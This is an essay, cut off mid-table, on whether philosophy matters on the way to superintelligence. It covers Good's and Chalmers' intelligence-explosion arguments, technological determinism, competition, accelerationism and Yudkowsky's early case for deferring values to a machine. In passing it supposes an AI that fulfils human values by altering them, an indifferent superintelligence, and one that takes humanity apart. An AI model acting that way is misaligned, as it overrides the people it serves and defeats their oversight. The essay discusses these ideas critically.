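# Does Philosophy Still Matter on the Way to Superintelligence?

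## What the dispute is about

Some people who expect a technological singularity hold that it depends only on technology and that philosophy is useless to the process. They think better chips, better algorithms and competition between companies will bring it about. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that history breaks with its past course. Most accounts of it involve superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts the argument of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea in a 2005 book. Kurzweil holds that technological progress is exponential, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns", and takes this trend to prove that the singularity is inevitable and close.

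The slogan that only technology matters combines separate claims about whether and when superintelligence will come, what will happen afterwards, and who should do the thinking. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

### The intelligence explosion

The main argument for a singularity is older than Kurzweil's. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough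 to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, left the condition out when quoting Good, but turned the rest into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

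1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will come.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He also qualifies every step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

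Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do so much faster. The second premise depends on people building the first AI with an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, and copying a human brain into a computer is not extendible on its own either, because a more accurate copy is not necessarily more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

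The third premise applies Good's step repeatedly. If the first AI+ exceeds its makers by some margin, and every system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, the series eventually passes any threshold, including the one for AI++. This works only if gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

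Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which the designers are programs that run on the computers they improve. If speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before speed became infinite. Either explosion could happen without the other.

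Even in this careful form, the argument leaves room for human choice. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to superintelligence were motivational, because people or the machines themselves might decide not to build the next system. He also wrote that what happens in a world with AI++ may depend largely on its values.

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good. These aims can conflict, since a user may intend harm and a developer may be wrong about what is good. Developers also cannot write goals directly into a system that learns. As Chalmers noted, they control only its initial state, the learning algorithm and the learning process. Some developers now train their models on a constitution, a written statement of how the model should act and why. How well this works depends largely on out-of-distribution generalization,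 or how a trained system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on.

### Three claims in one slogan

The arrival claim is that only technology decides whether and when superintelligence comes. The outcome claim is that technology and competition also decide how things go once it comes, regardless of what anyone values. The deferral claim is that philosophical questions can wait, because a superintelligence will answer them better than people can.

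The intelligence explosion argument supports the arrival claim at most, and Good's condition about docility counts against the outcome claim. The deferral claim needs a further premise, that a very intelligent system would also be disposed to find good answers and act on them. Philosophers have long disagreed about this. David Hume held that a being could have any values, however rational it was, while Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Hume was right, a superintelligence might work out what is good without being motivated to act on it. The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, is close to Hume's view, and Chalmers leans that way but isn't certain.

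A person can accept the arrival claim, or something near it, and reject the others. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, does this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that progress in the technology is "inexorable", but that people can change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the way they introduce AI to society. He urges researchers to learn how models work inside before the models become overwhelmingly powerful, and does not propose leaving that work to later, smarter machines. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes much the same combination, in which technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

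Amodei has since moved further from the slogan. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), repeats that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the legal principles Amodei proposes include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good described. Anyone who thinks such a law could work has given up at least the part of the arrival claim that concerns timing.

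### What counts as philosophy, and as useful

"Philosophy" can mean the university discipline. Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics had mostly ignored the singularity and left it to internet forums, popular books and workshops. Anyone judging the discipline by that record could fairly have called it useless on this subject.

Philosophy also covers the analysis of concepts, which people do inside and outside universities. For example, some critics of the intelligence explosion argument say that there is no single thing called intelligence. Chalmers answers that the argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises along with it. This raises a new problem, because greater programming ability might bring greater scientific ability but not greater wisdom.

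Ethics and the theory of value are the study of what is right and what is good, and they bear directly on the design of AI. Chalmers warns that an AI built to see that human values are fulfilled might do so by changing the values.

Philosophy can also mean the worldviews of the people who build AI, including convictions about what matters and what the future should be like that they may never have argued for. Good, for example, believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Amodei moved from biology to AI hoping it would speed up the search for cures. A developer who dismisses academic philosophy may still act on such a worldview every day.

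"Useful" is ambiguous too. Someone who calls philosophy useless may mean that it has no effect, or that it has no good effect. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a case where this difference matters in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Philosophers helped to defend the hypothesis that AI will soon improve itself far beyond human intelligence. According to Thorstad, that hypothesis then helped to shift donations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, from global health to preventing existential catastrophe. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. If he is right, a philosophical argument moved a lot of money, perhaps to worse uses. A donor who takes the danger seriously would agree that the argument had an effect, but would call it a good one.

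### Conceptual questions

Many of the disputed questions are conceptual. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines conceptual questions roughly as those for which nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but on which people can still make progress by considering arguments. One example is whether a particular AI system has moral status, that is, whether its interests count morally for their own sake.

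Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is an empirical question. Toxicologists can test it on animals and epidemiologists can follow people exposed to it. The work may take decades, but researchers broadly agree on what would settle the question. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a mathematical question. It was still unsolved when Cooper and colleagues used it as an example in September 2025. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified every step.

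No program can check an answer about moral status in this way. Part of the question is empirical, and Amodei expects that tools for looking inside models would help people judge whether AI systems are sentient. Somebody would still have to argue that sentience is what gives a being moral status.

### Where AI stands, and a doubt about the singularity

As of December 2026, AI does much of the work of making AI. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from hardly producing a working line of code to writing most of the code the big AI developers use, and in his September essay he describes a drastic acceleration since about the summer. Euronews reported in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) that some people wonder whether the Riemann proof marks the beginning of superintelligence. A superintelligence, as defined above, outdoes the best humans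 in nearly every field, so success in mathematics alone would not be enough. The loop of self-improvement has not fully closed either. If it had, a speed limit to prevent it would come too late.

Some philosophers doubt that the explosion will happen at all. Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that growth will stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Such a strong assumption needs strong evidence, and Thorstad finds a lot of evidence against it. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks can also slow a process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Energy,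 money and the laws of physics also limit growth, and in tasks from chess to weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in ability between them was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Thorstad also argues that the comparison conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did.

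The progress of 2026 makes it harder to expect an early slowdown. It is still consistent with Thorstad's view, because he allows for bursts of rapid growth and denies only that they last. World population, for example, grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century and then began to level off. Even if he is right, superintelligence could arrive through steady progress without an explosion, and people would then face most of the same questions about what it should value. Thorstad's argument is also philosophical, even though the claim he disputes looks like the most purely technical one in this debate.

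### Four positions

Technological determinists think that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. On this view, technology and competition will decide everything about superintelligence, including the outcome.

Others grant that the philosophical questions matter but would leave them to a superintelligence, perhaps through indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a list. The obvious worry is lock-in, where a decision or a set of values becomes very hard to reverse before better answers arrive. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Graham Clay, 2026) describes a related project that does not wait for superintelligence, a working prototype meant to supply "philosophy on demand" to people making consequential decisions.

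A third camp treats safe AI as an engineering problem that developers can solve without first settling what is good. The last camp holds that people build values and concepts into the technology whether they mean to or not, so some of the engineering is already philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) finds a similar sense running through the discussion of alignment, that the problem is hard partly because philosophy is hard. Carlsmith accepts some versions of that thought and rejects others, including the idea that people must build AIs they would trust as dictators of the universe.

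## The view that technology and competition decide everything

Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. This is the best-known slogan of technological determinism. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Marx with starting the modern debate and the economist Robert Heilbroner with renewing it among historians of technology. The people who now apply the idea to AI are mostly engineers, investors and economists. They use it to defend the arrival claim and often the outcome claim, though it supports the arrival claim far better.

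### A fixed order of inventions

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology advances along one main path, so that no society could reach nuclear power without first passing through steam and electricity. He gave three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Technology makes no great leaps; for example, nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. And scientists can usually make fair guesses about what will be possible in twenty-five or fifty years. Heilbroner thought this evidence made a fixed sequence plausible but did not prove it.

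He explained the sequence by what people know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small toy steam engine in antiquity. A useful engine needed large iron cylinders of fairly exact dimensions, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit piston to cylinder in the eighteenth century. They depended on a metalworking industry, which depended on slowly accumulated capital.

Heilbroner was more careful about technology's effect on society. A steam-driven factory needs workers who turn up on time and managers who coordinate them, whoever owns it. But the Soviet Union ran much the same factories as the capitalist countries, so Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". Heilbroner called his own view "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James. He was sure the age of the computer would bring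 the technician and the bureaucrat, but he could not say whether it would bring the capitalist or the commissar.

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has dropped most of this caution. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, "to a first approximation", already fixed the course of civilization.

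Their main evidence is also simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. AI seems to fit the pattern. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

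They add that societies without contact arrive at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, money, tax officials and a monarch, in a civilization that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years.

Simultaneous invention is strong evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had not invented the telephone, Gray would have. Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence that demand for an invention doesn't depend on what people value. Hall and Héroult used the same chemistry and hoped to sell to the same kind of market, and Whittle and von Ohain lived in countries about to go to war with each other. These cases don't show what happens when one society wants an invention and another doesn't.

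The evidence also reveals little about what determines the form an invention or a civilization takes. Heilbroner quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 methods of birth control, and reasons that inventions would not arrive in such clusters by chance. That is a fair point, but if there were 21 ways to fly, the fact that the time was ripe for flight did not determine which one people would use. Barnett and colleagues mention in passing that the Aztecs worshipped different gods from the Spanish. Anyone who cares what a civilization is for will think its gods are an important thing to leave undetermined.

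### Kurzweil's curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicts how fast technology will advance as well as in what direction. He argues that progress speeds up because evolution, including the evolution of technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of growth also increases. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it.

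Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was the fifth method to sustain this growth, after mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and something else to take over. *Machines of Loving Grace* records his best-known forecasts, an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and treats such forecasts as outrageous-sounding. The first sounds much less outrageous at the end of 2026.

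Still, a successful forecast doesn't show that the trend was inevitable. Kurzweil mentions a rival explanation of Moore's law from Randy Isaac of IBM, who called it a set of industry expectations and goals. For years, chip companies published joint roadmaps setting out what each generation of chips should achieve. If they kept to the curve partly because each expected the others to, a shared belief helped cause the trend. Kurzweil thinks there is a deeper cause, and the growth before Moore's law supports his view, since nobody in 1910 was planning for it.

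Kurzweil's law also doesn't support the claim about outcomes. He expects superhuman intelligences to seem to biological humans like "transcendent servants" who satisfy their needs. But his graph measures calculations per second per thousand dollars, and it would look the same if the machines had no interest in serving anybody.

### How competition punishes refusal

A fixed order of inventions explains what people can build, but not why a society that dislikes an invention so often ends up with it. Barnett and colleagues explain this with an example about cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that tools which only assist workers will lose to machines that replace workers, and that companies that insist on the tools will lose too.

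Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked out the general mechanism as an academic, in a thesis and a 2015 paper on technological determinism. He restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every group needs resources to keep up its way of living, and it competes for them with other groups.
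2. A new technology gives an economic or military advantage to any group that uses it well.
3. At least one group adopts it, whatever the others think.
4. That group grows richer or stronger, and the pressure on the others rises.
5. The others adopt the technology too, or they lose their resources to groups that have.

On this view, values that forbid a technology stop mattering under competition, because their holders either give them up or lose the means to live by them. An older view in the history of technology held that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His main example is Japan, whose rulers suppressed firearms for about two centuries until American steamships arrived in 1853.

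Usually the pressure is harder to see because people anticipate it. An aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the plane to crash, and a government reforms its army before an invasion. Dafoe thinks this is why historians who study daily decisions tend to find that ideas and personalities matter, while those who study centuries find competition. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon but cannot yet explain why. Critics can reply that if the pressure works through anticipation, the cause is a belief about competition, which may be exaggerated or false. Dafoe accepts that this is a real methodological problem.

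An example shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose two rival states, A and B, start with economies of the same size, and A adopts a technology that B's values forbid. Suppose also that B can no longer hold out once A's economy is three times the size of B's.

| Situation | A's yearly growth | B's yearly growth | When A is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology brings a lasting advantage | 5% | 2% | After 38 years |
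| The advantage is much larger | 12% | 2% | After 12 years |
| A gains 30% once, then grows as before | 2% | 2% | Never |
| Other states impose sanctions that cost A four points of growth | 1% | 2% | Never, and A falls behind |
| About once in 20 years, an accident halves A's economy | 5%, but about 1.4% with accidents | 2% | Probably never, and A tends to fall behind |

The mechanism is powerful when the advantage is large and compounds, when nothing else gives the same benefit, and when the winner can put pressure on the loser. Barnett and colleagues argue that some countries could do without nuclear power because coal, gas and rivers gave them the same benefit. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Dafoe, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long partly because its geography made it hard to invade. The advantage from technologies as general as steam or electricity often comes late, because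 a whole economy has to adjust to them first.

AI probably meets these conditions better than most technologies, since it is useful in nearly every kind of work and has no obvious substitute. But the sanctions in the table are a political choice, and they reverse the result. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that the Mechanize argument ignores this possibility. Humanity coordinates poorly now, but that can change, and a civilization that acted deliberately could choose its route through the tech tree. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago makes the more modest claim that people can at least develop some technologies before others. Amodei's proposed speed limit would be a small test of whether states can do what Kulveit describes.

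The accident in the last row raises a different problem. Competition favours technologies that leave their users better off overall, so in the long run it should favour safe ones. But this selection needs many competitors and many rounds, with survivors who can copy whatever succeeded. If the first superintelligence gives one state permanent control or kills everybody, competition ends before it can correct the mistake. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore least reliable for predicting outcomes in the scenario that believers in a sudden singularity expect.

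Competition removes ways of living that put a society at too great a disadvantage, but it doesn't select between values that have no effect on competitive strength. Two equally rich states may treat animals, prisoners or old people very differently, and neither will conquer the other because of it.

### Accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", turned determinism into a call to action. The movement began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". Verdon and his allies argued that life and civilization are ways in which matter captures and uses energy, that thermodynamics favours ever more of this, and that people should help the process along. They trusted markets to advance it better than any planner could.

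The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave similar ideas a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He cited Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and borrowed the philosopher Nick Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the way technology and markets feed each other. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. His list of enemies included the precautionary principle, tech ethics and talk of existential risk.

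Naming enemies fits badly with the claim that nothing can stop the machine. If that claim were true, the enemies would be harmless and the manifesto unnecessary. Barnett and colleagues have a better answer. They think people cannot choose where technology leads but can choose whether to get there sooner, and that doing so is worthwhile because of the cures, wealth and relief from pain it would bring. That position is consistent, but like Amodei's speed limit, it implies that people can affect when technology arrives. It also needs the moral premise that sooner is better.

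Whether that premise holds depends on the risk that AI kills everyone. About 62 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion. Even if AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay that reduced the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point would, on average, save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. It is hard to know whether a delay would reduce the risk that much. Some people also think averages are the wrong way to compare a certain loss with a small chance of extinction, and the growth of computing power doesn't settle either question.

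### The bitter lesson and the uses of philosophy

Within AI research, the case against philosophy is more specific. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have worked best by a large margin. He thinks researchers go wrong by planning as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case it would make sense to build in human knowledge. But computing soon becomes far cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it does better.

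Sutton's first example is chess. Most researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search instead. Sutton recalls that the defeated researchers "were not good losers". Much the same pattern followed in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His conclusion should make philosophers of mind uncomfortable. He argues that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents and build in only the methods a system needs to discover such things itself.

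This view has held up very well as a claim about how to make AI capable. The language models of 2026 contain no theory of meaning that a philosopher wrote down. But the view offers less guidance on what AI should be for. Somebody still has to decide what to reward when a system learns from rewards, and more computing power will also make the system better at pursuing a badly chosen reward.

The bitter lesson also leaves out the origins of the computer. The computers that carry out all this search and learning came out of work on logic, much of it by people trying to answer philosophical questions. George Boole set out in 1854 to describe the laws of thought in algebra. Gottlob Frege invented modern logic in 1879 because he wanted to show that arithmetic rests on logic alone. In 1936 Alan Turing asked what it means to follow a definite procedure, in order to settle whether such a procedure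 could decide every question of logic. His answer, an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, became the theoretical model of the computer. Claude Shannon, who had learned of Boole's algebra in a philosophy course, showed in his master's thesis that the algebra describes electrical switches.

Even neural networks, the great success of the bitter lesson, have roots in philosophy. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of one in 1943, in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, using notation borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In 1950 Turing suggested in *Mind*, a philosophy journal, that people might program a child's mind and educate it instead of programming an adult's, an idea similar to Sutton's advice.

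A determinist can answer that simultaneous invention happens in logic as well. Alonzo Church solved Turing's problem independently in the same year, and engineers in Japan and the Soviet Union found the algebra of switches without Shannon. This seems right, and it means the world would have had computers without Turing. But if inventions depend on earlier discoveries, and some of those discoveries were answers to conceptual questions, then philosophy helped make those inventions possible, even if no particular philosopher was indispensable.

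Philosophical assumptions have also shaped what researchers count as success. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the field's name to a grant proposal that John McCarthy wrote with Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. The proposal rested on a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. O'Sullivan is similarly critical of Turing's test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for human in a written conversation. The test set aside consciousness and experience, which in O'Sullivan's view helped turn intelligence into something that people could measure, rank and expect machines to surpass. This was a philosophical choice with consequences, whether one considers it a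 mistake or a very fruitful simplification.

The philosophers who criticized AI have a mixed record. Hubert Dreyfus, the most prominent of them, argued from 1965 on that researchers had wrongly assumed the mind works by applying rules to explicit facts. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he held that human skill depends on bodily know-how and on a background sense of what matters, which nobody could write down in full. He was right about the programs of his time, which still lacked common sense after researchers had spent decades entering facts and rules by hand.

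But Dreyfus inferred too much from this. He scorned chess programs and lost to one in 1967. He later allowed that neural networks escaped part of his criticism, but doubted that they could generalize as people do without similar bodies and needs. Systems with no body now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge used one to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Dreyfus and Sutton agree that programmers cannot write down the contents of a mind. Dreyfus thought this was a serious obstacle, but Sutton thought machines could learn those contents themselves, and so far Sutton has been right.

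Dreyfus's case also counts in favour of determinism, because his criticism was largely correct and published early, yet it did not redirect the field. A few researchers changed their minds, notably Terry Winograd, but most of the others switched to learning when cheap computing and large amounts of data made it work better than rules.

### Bridges, bicycles and prophets

Historians and sociologists of technology turned against determinism so thoroughly in the 1980s that Dafoe's teachers at Cornell told him nobody serious held it. Langdon Winner's view was more complicated than that of many who cite him. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argued that designers can build political arrangements into things. His famous example is the urban planner Robert Moses, who supposedly built bridges on Long Island too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers from the beaches. Historians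 have since disputed the story, and Dafoe tells it only as an allegation. The wide, straight boulevards of Paris are a safer example, since they made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot.

Winner also thought that some technologies require particular political arrangements. Nuclear power needs central control and heavy security, whereas a community can run its own solar panels. This is a form of determinism, although it leaves people a choice at the start. By this reasoning, a society that builds superintelligence in a few enormous data centres may later find that this decision also determined who governs.

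Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker went further in 1984, showing that the modern bicycle was not the obvious end point of a single line of development. Young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and dangerous, while women and older riders wanted something safer, and for years these groups disagreed about what problem a bicycle was supposed to solve. The air-filled tyre began as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not consider vibration a problem, laughed at the tyre until riders who used it began to win races.

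The end of that story supports Dafoe's view at least as well as Pinch and Bijker's. Different groups wanted different things, but a contest with a clear winner helped settle the matter. Without the races, those groups might have taken much longer to accept the tyre. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* has an example that is harder for determinists to explain. Families were going to have some way of keeping food cold, but household refrigerators run on electricity rather than gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago.

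O'Sullivan objects to the word "inevitable" because, he argues, technology leaders' predictions of superintelligence help make themselves come true. In his account, investors fund AI because superintelligence seems near, researchers join the companies they expect to build it, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions. Other approaches to AI are then left without enough resources, and the prediction comes true because it attracted money and talent. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan thinks they mean "you can't stop us". Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognized an antidemocratic slant in determinism, since people who think a technology is unavoidable have no reason to ask for a vote on it.

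Part of this argument has dated quickly. O'Sullivan wrote in December 2025 that since the middle of the last century forecasters had been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that the date kept slipping. After the progress of 2026, those past delays are a poor reason to expect another. A claim can also be convenient for the people who make it and still be correct.

O'Sullivan's account of self-fulfilling prophecy is stronger. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for a job and help "accelerate the inevitable". If enough engineers believe them, automation will come sooner. A determinist can reply that the engineers would otherwise have gone to a competitor, which is why one company's restraint changes so little. O'Sullivan wants restraint on a larger scale, including publicly owned computing resources and international limits on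 the most dangerous research. He also points to organizations that already run data projects on different principles, such as the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada. These show that alternatives are possible, but not that they would survive, because they have not yet had to compete with the big developers for anything the developers wanted.

### Whether, when, in what form and by whom

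Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify which outcomes technology is supposed to determine. The determinists' evidence is strongest on whether people will build a technology at all. If a technology is feasible, brings a large advantage and has no substitute, we can reasonably expect somebody to build it unless the major powers jointly prevent it.

Dafoe thinks the breakthroughs in neural networks could not have come much earlier than they did, and could hardly have come much later. Researchers had the basic ideas long before they could use them, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can stumble on the breakthroughs. This argument is convincing for ideas that a student can test, but less so for systems that only a handful of companies can afford to train, because the decisions of a few boards and governments could shift the date by years.

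Developing a safety method a few years earlier may matter a lot. Dafoe's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers who worried about the safety of advanced AI developed it, and it then helped to make chatbots useful. Dafoe guesses that without them, the market might have demanded the same thing about two years later. AI has changed so much since 2024 that a two-year difference could decide whether a safety method is ready before the systems that need it.

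The form a technology takes and who owns it are even more open. It made little difference to telephone users whether Bell or Gray held the patent, but who builds superintelligence first could make an enormous difference, because the builder chooses what to train it to do. The essay *human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this curtails human agency. It also criticizes another writer for leaning towards the view that history depends on the will and wisdom of powerful individuals. Dafoe, who explained how competition overrides values, leans a little towards that view himself and has spent his career since then trying to influence what a few decision makers value. He left academic work for DeepMind partly because he believes that a great deal depends, at pivotal moments, on the ideas and character of the people present.

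### Determinism as a philosophical thesis

One could reply that "only technology matters" is itself a philosophical claim, because it is about what causes what in history and what would have happened if people had held different beliefs. Nobody can establish it from chip prices alone. Marx, who gave the view its slogan, had a doctorate in philosophy.

The reply correctly shows that determinists have to defend a philosophical position and cannot simply appeal to engineering, but it does not show that philosophy affects events. A philosopher of history could truthfully say that philosophy does not affect history, just as a geologist can truthfully say that geology does not cause earthquakes.

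This objection works better against people who publish manifestos. Andreessen wrote his to change how investors, engineers and politicians behave, so he must believe that arguments about what is good can change behavior. The objection also works against anyone who moves from saying that full automation is coming to saying that it is welcome. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but complains that the Mechanize founders argue for it at length and then defend the result as good in a paragraph and a half, without evidence. Competition could explain why every country ends up with the same machines, but not why that would be good. When Barnett and colleagues write that "we should be glad", they appeal to longer lives, less pain and a greater capacity for joy, reasons that only someone with a view about what is good can give.

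## The view that philosophy can be left to a superintelligence

Determinists tend to think that philosophy makes little difference to how superintelligence turns out, while people who hold the deferral claim often think it matters so much that they would rather leave it to a better philosopher than any now alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, argued for a reckless form of this view as a teenager and has spent much of his career since warning against it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a more careful argument, which covers only the questions that can wait.

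### If life has a meaning, a machine will find it

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted an argument for building superintelligence that would persuade even people who had no idea whether anything matters. He reconstructed it in 2008, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, no choice is better than any other, and the possibility drops out of the calculation.
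3. So people should act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Philosophers have argued about the question for 2,500 years, so it is probably too hard for humans.
5. A superintelligence could find the answer and would act on it.
6. So people should build one, and quickly.

He also answered the fear that the machine would wipe out humanity. He argued that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case nobody had a reason to hold back.

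Yudkowsky warns that he distrusts his memory of all this, but he published much of it at the time. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) thought it moderately probable that life is meaningless, but wrote that this possibility "cancels out" when people decide where to put their effort. He expected arbitrary goals to break down as a machine grew more intelligent, because "questions of morality are questions of truth". He gave an 85% chance that rational goals were certain to win past some level of intelligence. He conceded that humans might not like the result, since the ultimate good might involve taking humanity apart for its atoms. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". In an email that December, he explained the hurry by saying that he wanted AI to end human history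 "before it gets ugly", for instance, before a nanotechnological war.

The cancelling step is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that life has a meaning. If it does, building the machine is worth 100 and not building it is worth 10. If it doesn't, both are worth zero. The expected values are then 1 and 0.1, so building is ten times as good, and this ratio is the same at any probability above zero. Yudkowsky later pointed out that the step also works if every outcome is worth 100 instead of zero when life has no meaning, since only the differences between outcomes matter.

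He left out the possibility that things matter, to humans or even objectively, while a very intelligent machine remains indifferent to them. The table adds this possibility, with invented numbers.

| Possibility | Chance | Value of building quickly | Value of not building |
|---|---|---|---|
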